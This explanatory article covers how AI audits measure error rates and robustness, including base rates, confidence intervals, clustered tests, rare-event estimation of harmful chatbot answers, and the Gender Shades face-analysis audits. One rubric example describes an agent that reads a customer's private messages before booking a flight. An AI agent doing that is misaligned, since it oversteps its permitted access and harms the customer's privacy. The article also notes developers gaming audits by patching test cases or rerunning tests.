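# Measuring Error Rates and Robustness in AI Audits

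## What an AI audit measures and what counts as an error

An AI audit evaluates an AI system, or the organisation running it, against stated criteria and ends with a report to someone who can act on the findings, such as the system's owner, a regulator, a court or the public. The practice descends from field studies of the 1960s, in which American social scientists tested whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. In the interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (Penn Engineering, 2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa names SABRE, the airline booking software that American Airlines developed in 1960, as the subject of one of the earliest known AI audits. Rival airlines noticed that flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and collected data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display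 bias".

The word "audit" is looser here than in accounting. A company under financial audit must hand over its records, whereas most AI auditors work from outside, without the company's cooperation. Official and academic documents also use "audit" and "assessment" in various ways, as the US telecommunications agency noted in NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023); often "assessment" means an internal review and "audit" an external one. Some definitions make independence a condition. The engineering body IEEE does so in the definition that Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, quote, and so do Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*

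*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself, as Amazon did before it dropped a hiring algorithm that the review had found to discriminate against women. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines the company. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the company, as when the news organisation ProPublica analysed a company's criminal risk scores in 2016. Companies do not always follow these definitions. The hiring-software firm pymetrics funded a study, which its employees co-wrote, and marketed it as a "third-party audit"; many researchers objected in an open letter. Experts also use the terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for "third-party" audits of the leading AI developers but allows the developer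 to pay the auditor, which would make the audit second-party under the older definition.

Internal auditors usually see more than external ones but publish less, so an auditor's position affects the audit's results as well as their credibility. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to estimate an error rate on inputs the auditor chooses, and Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat it as the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the actual system. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its intermediate computations, and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input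 would change the output. Grey-box access covers some of these internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers company records such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

How far a measured error rate can be trusted depends on what the auditor can access and what the developer knows beforehand. Auditors with access to gradients can search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, so an audit that only queries the model may miss failures that a stronger search would find. Training records can reveal that the test questions were in the training data, in which case a low error rate partly reflects memorization. A developer who knows the test in advance can correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to tell readers how much an audit relies on trusting the company's claims. Auditors could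 rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### The four outcomes of a yes/no decision

Suppose a benefits agency has 100,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent. That 1% is the base rate, the share of cases in the population that are truly positive, meaning they are the kind the system looks for. The agency's detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Every claim then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is fraudulent and whether the detector flags it.

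| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 (false positives) | 94,050 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Each of the common rates divides part of this table by a total, and much confusion comes from losing track of which total. The false negative rate is the share of frauds that the detector misses, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Its complement, the 90% caught, is the recall. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the detector flags, 4,950 of 99,000, or 5%. Positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, 900 of 5,850, or about 15%, so about 85% of flagged claims are honest.

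A 5% false positive rate and an 85% share of wrong flags can describe the same software because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *r* and *f* stay the same, about two in three flags are correct at a base rate of 10%, but fewer than one in fifty are correct at 0.1%. A vendor who tested this detector on a file with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims could truthfully report that 95% of its flags were correct.

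Overall error also hides the problem. The detector gets 5,050 of 100,000 claims wrong, an error prevalence (the share of outputs that are wrong, over a stated population) of about 5%. A system that flags nobody gets only the 1,000 frauds wrong, or 1%, so by this measure the agency should switch the detector off. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), from the ICO, the UK data-protection regulator, gives the opposite case, a spam filter that labels everything as spam. If 90% of incoming email is spam, the filter is 90% accurate, but no genuine message gets through. Compared with flagging nobody, a detector removes one error for each fraud it catches and adds one for each honest claim it flags, so it lowers the overall error only if more than half its flags are right. With this detector's rates, that requires a base rate of fraud above roughly 5.3%.

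Readers therefore can't interpret an error rate unless its author states the kind of error and the population. The fraud detector is both "95% accurate" and "wrong in 85% of its accusations". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that audits without clear standards can give false assurance, and an accuracy figure reported alone can easily do so.

The population can matter as much as the kind of error. Metaxa's group tested chatbots on questions about US abortion law. Penn Engineering reports that the answers were about 78% accurate on average across the fifty states, but accuracy ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont and was much lower in states with more restrictions.

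### Ground truth, rubrics and judges

The fraud table can be filled in only if somebody knows which claims are fraudulent. Ground truth is the answer that a scorer treats as correct. For a tumour detector, it might be what doctors later established about each patient. Sometimes auditors have to compile the ground truth themselves. Metaxa's group assembled a dataset of the law in each state, by procedure, week of pregnancy and exception, before scoring thousands of chatbot responses. Other questions may have no ground truth to compile. Whether a social media post is offensive is a matter of judgement, and the ICO points out that a system can look highly accurate when it merely reproduces the average opinion of the people who labelled the test data.

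When an AI system writes free text or works as an agent, carrying out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages, there is rarely a single right output to compare with. Auditors therefore use a rubric, which is a written definition of failure with rules for scoring it, and a judge, which is the person, rule or model that applies the rubric.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the example of measuring how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The final percentage depends on every decision the auditor makes. The auditor first chooses the groups, then defines demeaning text, then ties the definition to things a reader can point to, such as a sentence that equates a group with an animal or a disease. The auditor also chooses the annotators. Linguists are trained to spot the patterns, members of the groups have experience of them, and crowdworkers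 are cheap but may need more training. The auditor then writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, runs a pilot to find disagreements, and sets a rule for combining the scores.

A rubric for auditing an agent must also specify whether to score the finished task or the steps the agent took. An agent that reads a customer's private messages before booking the right flight would pass a rubric that scores the finished task but fail one that scores the steps.

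The judge also makes errors, and the same arithmetic applies to it as to the fraud detector. Suppose a chatbot demeans someone in 1% of its answers, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The audit will report a failure rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. When failures are rare, most of the answers flagged by a judge that seems quite accurate can be false positives.

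A perfectly consistent judge can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it captures. A count of slurs, for instance, is a poor measure of demeaning text because it misses sentences that liken people to vermin without using a slur. Wallach and colleagues add that a measure that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, so an auditor who reuses a test for a new purpose has to check its validity again.

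The estimand is the exact quantity a score is meant to estimate. A score of 80% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) might estimate accuracy on those questions or on all questions of that type. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Both estimates can be the same percentage, but the second is more uncertain because it must account for chance in which questions were included in the test. The same data may therefore show a significant difference between two models on the benchmark without showing which is better on all questions of that type. Most people who read a benchmark score probably want to know the generalized accuracy.

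### Robustness to what?

An error rate describes a system's performance under the conditions of the test. Robustness is how well performance holds when those conditions change, so calling a system robust tells readers little unless you specify the change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay stable, from "robustness to what", the disturbance it should withstand.

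Robustness can mean resistance to any of three kinds of disturbance. Noise is accidental corruption of the input, such as a smudged scan or a mistyped date on a claim form. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use. For example, a recession brings in claimants unlike any in last year's files, and a detector that worked last year starts to misjudge them. In a deliberate attack, somebody designs the input to produce the wrong answer, as when a fraudster submits variations of a claim until one gets through. Tamponi and colleagues call resistance to noise and distribution shift "natural" robustness, since neither involves an opponent, and resistance to attack "adversarial" robustness.

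Good results under noise or distribution shift are weak evidence that a system will withstand attack. A detector that misses one fraudulent claim in 10,000 is very robust to accident, but an attacker who finds that claim can submit it again every month, and the detector will miss it every time. Not every system needs every kind of robustness. Resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who uses a model to forecast the spread of a virus.

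Robustness in all three senses concerns what the model does with its inputs. The security of the surrounding system is a separate matter, which includes whether an intruder can steal the model, read the claims database or alter the logs. A server with a default password is insecure even if no fraudster can fool the detector running on it.

Legal language separates robustness from cybersecurity less clearly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act as concerned with how systems behave under interference rather than with theft or copying of the model, and treats resistance to deliberate bypassing of safeguards as robustness. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists measures against adversarial attacks and poisoning (tampering with the training data) as a cybersecurity duty under the same article. An audit report may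 therefore put tests of the model's answers under "cybersecurity" and include no attacks under "robustness".

### Where values enter

Error and robustness seem more objective than fairness and due process, the legal right to notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest a decision. Two auditors who test the same detector on the same claims, using the same ground truth, will both count 4,950 false flags. No comparable count settles whether a refusal letter gave adequate reasons, and measures of fairness can conflict. In 2023, NTIA accepted that consensus standards might be difficult or impossible to create for some features of trustworthy AI. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) makes the related point that some expectations can be measured, while others become visible only over a long period. A good score on the measurable expectations doesn't show that a system meets the others. Raji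 and colleagues compare an AI system that passes its engineering checks but falls short of its owner's ethical commitments to a power plant that runs reliably but pollutes.

But the two auditors agree on the count only because someone has already decided what counts as an error. Suppose half of the 1,000 "frauds" are people who forgot to report a week's work. If the agency reclassifies them as honest mistakes, and the detector had caught them at the same rate as the others, the share of correct flags drops from 15% to under 8%, even though the software hasn't changed.

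Someone also has to decide which errors are worse. In the ICO's example of a filter for job applications, a false positive wastes an interview, while a false negative denies a qualified person the chance of a job. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, whose operator may accept false alerts to catch most thieves. The benefits agency's detector catches 900 frauds but also raises 4,950 false flags, so it is better than doing nothing only for someone who considers a missed fraud more than 5.5 times as bad as a false flag. A finance ministry and a family living on the benefit could reasonably disagree about that, and the answer also depends on whether a flag triggers a phone call or stops the payments. An auditor who reports both counts lets readers weigh the errors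 themselves, whereas reporting only the 5% overall error treats them as equally bad.

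## How many tests it takes to establish an error rate

The benefits agency's table shows the true status of all 100,000 claims. Auditors almost never have that information, so they investigate a few hundred claims, or send a chatbot a few thousand prompts, and estimate the error rate of the whole population from the share of failures in the sample.

### Intervals for a failure share

Suppose an auditor draws 400 claims at random and finds that the detector got 20 of them wrong, or 5%. Another random 400 might have contained 14 errors or 27. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the auditor repeated the sampling many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true error rate.

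To derive the textbook interval, score each test 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the true failure rate is *p*, a single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's failure share and the true rate. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Putting the observed share *p̂* in place of the unknown *p* gives

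*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

For 20 errors in 400 claims, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points and the interval runs from 2.9% to 7.1%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so halving the interval's width takes four times as many tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges AI developers to print the standard error beside every test score, but according to *evalci* (2026), the literature on language models has largely treated test scores as exact measurements.

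The formula becomes unreliable when failures are rare. With one failure in 100 tests, it gives an interval from −1% to 3%. With none, it gives an interval from zero to zero, although 100 tests can't prove that a system never fails. A system with a true failure rate of 1% will get through 100 tests without a failure 37% of the time, so the "95%" interval misses the true rate at least that often. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports a simulation of 80,000 small test sets in which the formula's 95% intervals captured the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. That average understates the problem for systems that rarely fail, because the simulation spread the true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%, and the formula does worst near those two extremes.

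The Wilson interval avoids the problem by computing the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed share. It keeps every *p* for which |*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

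The "exact" or Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation. It rules out a rate only if, at that rate, the chance of seeing at least as many failures as observed, or the chance of seeing at most as many, is below 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually makes the interval wider.

| Failures in 100 tests | Simple normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
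| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson or a Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares methods on simulated and real evaluation data, makes Wilson the default for yes/no outcomes. Bowyer and colleagues' disagreement with Miller is limited, since they accept the simple formula for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions. When failures are rare, though, the number of failures matters more than the number of tests. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row, in which case the simple formula will again give a rate of exactly zero.

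### The rule of three

A clean test has a bound that is easy to derive. If the failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is

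*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

One hundred clean tests therefore show only that the rate is below about 3%. (The limits in the table are higher because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, whereas the rule of three allows 5% on one side.) Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the auditor needs about 47,000 tests to show the same limit.

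A system has to be much better than the threshold to pass such a test reliably. One that fails once in 20,000 cases has half the failure rate that the 1-in-10,000 standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. At one failure in 100,000, the chance is 74%. For safety-critical software, the number of tests required becomes impractical. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure.

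These bounds are also valid only if the auditor fixes the number of tests in advance. Ray and Thakkar point out that someone who watches the interval and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. "Anytime-valid" intervals, which hold at every sample size simultaneously, remove this restriction but are somewhat wider. A developer can also cheat by repeating the whole test. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing a 30,000-run test without a failure, so a developer who repeats the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one such result to show the auditor.

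### Finding a failure is easier than measuring the rate

If each check has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this formula to plan audits in which researchers at AI companies must explain AI-written work to show that they understand it. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same probability. Both figures assume that the auditors choose contributions at random and that failures are independent.

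Seventeen audits can reveal a problem but are far too few to measure the failure rate precisely. If four of them fail, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from about 10% to 47%. Estimating a 25% rate to within five percentage points takes about 290 audits. If none of the 17 fails, the auditors can rule out rates above about 16%, but a company where 5% of contributions would fail still has a 42% chance of passing all 17.

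A tester who searches for a failure and finds one learns even less about the error rate. Ray and Thakkar imagine a terrain warning system for aircraft. Testing has shown that its alarm sounds too late at a particular combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain, but the authority that certifies the aircraft still has to find out how often flights meet those conditions.

### When the tests are not independent

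All of these calculations assume that each test is drawn independently from the population, but AI tests often aren't. Miller's example is a reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of the questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten questions on ten passages.

The clustered standard error corrects for this. If *s* is the score on a question and *s̄* is the average score, then

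SE²(clustered) = SE²(simple) + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the correction vanishes. If they always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation. On real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered error was 1.10 times the simple one on one reading test and 3.05 times on another. On a test that repeats the same maths questions in many languages, it was 1.88 times. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, a factor of 3.05 means that the simple formula treated the test as about nine times larger than it effectively was.

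Repeated runs of one prompt are also a cluster. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so auditors often run each prompt several times and average the results. Averaging removes some of the randomness within each question but adds no information about other questions. In Miller's worked example, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and more runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller also warns against turning down the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, because that changes the behavior the auditor is trying to measure.

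Auditors can go most badly wrong when every test comes back clean. Suppose 30,000 clean tests consist of 300 prompts run 100 times each. If failures depend mainly on the prompt, the auditor effectively has about 300 tests, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, not 0.01%. The clustered standard error doesn't fix this, because when every score is the same, all the products in its correction are zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered standard error was unreliable in small samples generally. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

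Clustering also determines how best to spend a testing budget. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBenchCAD*, tested five AI systems that write programs for computer-aided design. A program may draw a part correctly but break when the user changes the thickness or the diameter of a hole, so the tests had three levels: design tasks, programs that the system wrote for each task, and edits to each program. With *q* tasks, *g* programs per task and *k* of *M* possible edits per program, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

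σ²(tasks)/*q* + σ²(programs)/*qg* + (1/*k* − 1/*M*) σ²(edits)/*qg*.

Using more edits per program reduces only the last term. For one system, going from 4 edits per program to all 16 cut the number of programs that fit within the fixed budget from 184 to 48, and the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate rose by 69%. For another, whose programs took more of the budget to generate, the same change reduced the mean squared error by 58%. So checking each output more thoroughly can make the audit less accurate overall. Treating the programs as independent also made the intervals too narrow. They contained the reference rate 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 95.3% for intervals that accounted for the three levels.

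### Getting more out of fewer tests

An auditor who knows something about where the failures are can estimate the error rate much more precisely than with a simple random sample. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups of known size, tests each group separately and weights the results by group size. The benefits detector's own flags make useful groups, because about 85% of its decisions on flagged claims are wrong, compared with about 0.1% on unflagged claims. A random sample of 1,000 claims estimates the overall error rate of 5% with a standard error of 0.7 points. Checking 500 flagged and 500 unflagged claims reduces the standard error to 0.17 points. A simple random sample would need about 17,000 claims to be as precise.

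The improvement applies only to the overall rate. The 500 unflagged claims in the sample will probably include no missed fraud. If so, by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of all unflagged claims, or about 565, could still be missed frauds. The detector caught 900 frauds, so its recall could be anywhere from 61% to 100%.

Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to harmful answers from chatbots. They first add a vector to the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version that complies with harmful requests more often. They sample *k* answers *x* from the unsafe version, and a judge scores each one as harmful (*h* = 1) or not (*h* = 0). If *P*(*x*) is the probability of the answer under the original model and *Q*(*x*)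 is its probability under the unsafe one, the estimated rate of harmful answers is

(1/*k*) Σ [*P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*)] *h*(*xᵢ*).

For example, if 30 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 600 times as likely under that version as under the original, the original's estimated rate is 30/500 ÷ 600, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the original can. In practice the two versions must also be similar, because if the original fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, most samples will miss that failure and the estimate will usually be too low.

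Angell and colleagues checked the method against brute-force sampling of 10,000 answers per question, using five fairly small models and 313 harmful questions. The method gave similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. In the brute-force runs, Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but over 10,000 attempts the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording mattered just as much. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, so a precise estimate for one wording is poor evidence about another. The method also requires white-box access.

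Adaptive methods use earlier results to decide where to test next. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model partway through its answers and shift the remaining budget to the partial answers that look likeliest to end in failure. They judge this from the model's internal representations, which again requires white-box access. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the outputs. They break a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

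*P*(severe) = *P*(level 1) × *P*(level 2 given level 1) × … × *P*(severe given the last level).

To estimate how often a model gives excessively long answers, one of the behaviours they study, Eshra and colleagues use a sampler that finds the prompts producing the longest tenth of answers, explores variations of those prompts, keeps the longest tenth again, and so on. Four such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, although no step involves anything rarer than one in ten. Some of their estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. But the method needs a failure that can be measured by degree and a precisely defined probability distribution of prompts. To create that distribution, they use a second model to turn random numbers into strings of word fragments, and the estimates changed substantially when they changed the second model. They therefore describe the results as reference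 measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will encounter the behaviour.

### Combining sampling with proof

Sampling is wasteful when most inputs are obviously safe. If the auditor can prove that a program never fails on some region of its inputs, they can run all the tests on the rest. Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, does this automatically. The user supplies the program, the condition to check and the probability of each input in real use. DiSE divides the inputs into regions along the program's own branches ("if *x* is less than 50, …"). At each step, it either uses an automated solver to try to prove that every input in a region has the same outcome, or runs the program on random inputs from that region. It selects whichever action is estimated to reduce uncertainty more for the computation required.

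One example is a safety monitor that always returns "safe" for inputs below 50 and may fail on larger ones, depending on a condition too complex for the solver. Inputs below 50 make up 99.43% of real use, and one call to the solver resolves all of them by proof. DiSE then samples only from the remaining 0.57%, where each run is 176 times as informative as a run on a random input. The final margin of error is the sampling uncertainty in the tested regions, weighted by their probability, plus the full probability of any region that DiSE has neither tested nor resolved by proof.

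The reduction in runs can be very large. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether the rate of an event that occurs 0.67% of the time was above or below a threshold. DiSE needed about 520 runs no matter how close the threshold was to the true rate, while plain sampling was still undecided after 200,000 runs when the gap was 0.05 percentage points or less. By the same logic, if a proof covers all but a thousandth of real use, a one-in-a-billion guarantee takes three million runs instead of three billion.

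On ordinary programs the advantage was smaller. Ray and Thakkar tested three methods on 126 programs from a software-verification competition, allowing up to 2,000 runs each. DiSE found the exact rate for 59 programs, compared with 51 for a method that used only proof and none for plain sampling. But plain sampling gave the narrower interval on 62 of the 126, and it had the smallest median margin of error, at 0.0005 compared with 0.0030 for DiSE and 0.043 for proof alone. In another experiment, plain sampling also needed less computation once the event's rate exceeded about 1%. The 126 programs came from an initial set of 601, and most of the others were excluded because they used features that DiSE doesn't support or took too long to run.

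DiSE handles deterministic programs that do whole-number arithmetic, but not the floating-point calculations that neural networks depend on. For now, an auditor could use it on the conventional code around an AI model, such as the rules that use a fraud score to decide whether to stop a payment, but not on the model itself. The guarantee also holds only if the user has the right distribution of inputs. The competition programs came without a distribution, so Ray and Thakkar assumed one in which small numbers were the most common.

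### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A developer may have a thousand test prompts and expect a billion real ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from the first set to the second in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Even a prompt that has produced only harmless answers has some small probability of producing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast the highest one that will occur in deployment.

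The method first estimates the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt and converts it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extending the line to a share of 1/*n* forecasts the score of the worst prompt among *n*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme tail of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel, this relationship is approximately linear.

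Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than the top ten. In a safety test, it is better to forecast too high than too low. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that.

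Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many more samples. Angell and colleagues replaced this measure with their importance-sampling estimates and found that forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 questions, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. This was an easier test because the forecast covered only about twice as many prompts as it was based on, and many of those were rewordings of questions already in the sample.

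Extrapolation works only if real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and the sample is large enough for its ten worst cases to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but their experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to train the system so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. It also warns that if ordinary safety training reduces every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the tail stays the same, and a forecast that was too low before training may still be too low.

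### A sample from the wrong population

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each try it on 1,000 images. The first uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while the second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany, where the customer will use the system, has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use will be 90.7%. Neither tester's 95% interval (roughly 92% to 95% for the first and 84% to 88% for the second) includes that figure. Testing a million images each in the same proportions would make the intervals very narrow but leave them centred on 94% and 86%. Similarly, a larger sample would not correct the errors of a judge that scores answers wrongly.

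Both testers could recover the right answer by weighting cats and dogs according to their real numbers, as in stratified sampling. They could do this only because they know the real proportions and have tested both animals. Weighting cannot make up for cases missing from the sample, such as the claimants a new recession brings in.

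## Error rates from controlled tests

In a controlled test, the auditor chooses the inputs and knows, or can judge, the right answers. The auditor can include enough members of a small group to measure that group's error rate, and can compare several systems on identical cases. But the overall error rate depends on the mix of cases the auditor picked, so it applies to real users only after reweighting, as with Wiesbrock's cats and dogs.

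### Face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a face as male or female. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in one US government set, IJB-A. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into "lighter" and "darker" halves. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new set, darker-skinned men 25%, lighter-skinned women 23% and lighter-skinned men 30%.

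In the spring of 2017, Microsoft's software misclassified 6.3% of the faces, Face++'s 10.0% and IBM's 12.1%. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, respectively, while no company's software misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95% interval around IBM's 34.7% runs from roughly 29% to 40%, and chance can't explain the gap with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru label these figures as one minus positive predictive value, but the numbers in their table are consistent only if they are the share of each group's faces that the software misclassified.

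The balanced set exposed errors that a typical set would have hidden. If the test had used IJB-A's mix of people and each group's error rate had stayed the same, IBM's overall error would have been about 5% and Microsoft's about 2%.

Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality did not fully account for the differences in error rates. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the researchers looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no other errors in this group. The researchers left open whether skin colour itself caused the errors or was associated with facial shapes and styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

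A follow-up audit in August 2018 ran the same portraits through new versions of the three products, and through software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Share of faces misclassified | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
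| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

The named companies improved most where the audit had found the most errors, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. This is fairly good evidence that publicity prompted the improvements, but it isn't proof, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving as well. A company could also improve on parliamentary portraits without improving as much on other photographs.

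IBM replicated the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the follow-up audit found. IBM counted only the faces its software classified with more than 99% confidence. Leaving out the uncertain cases is reasonable if a customer would also discard them, but a customer who uses every answer will see an error rate closer to 17%.

### Face recognition

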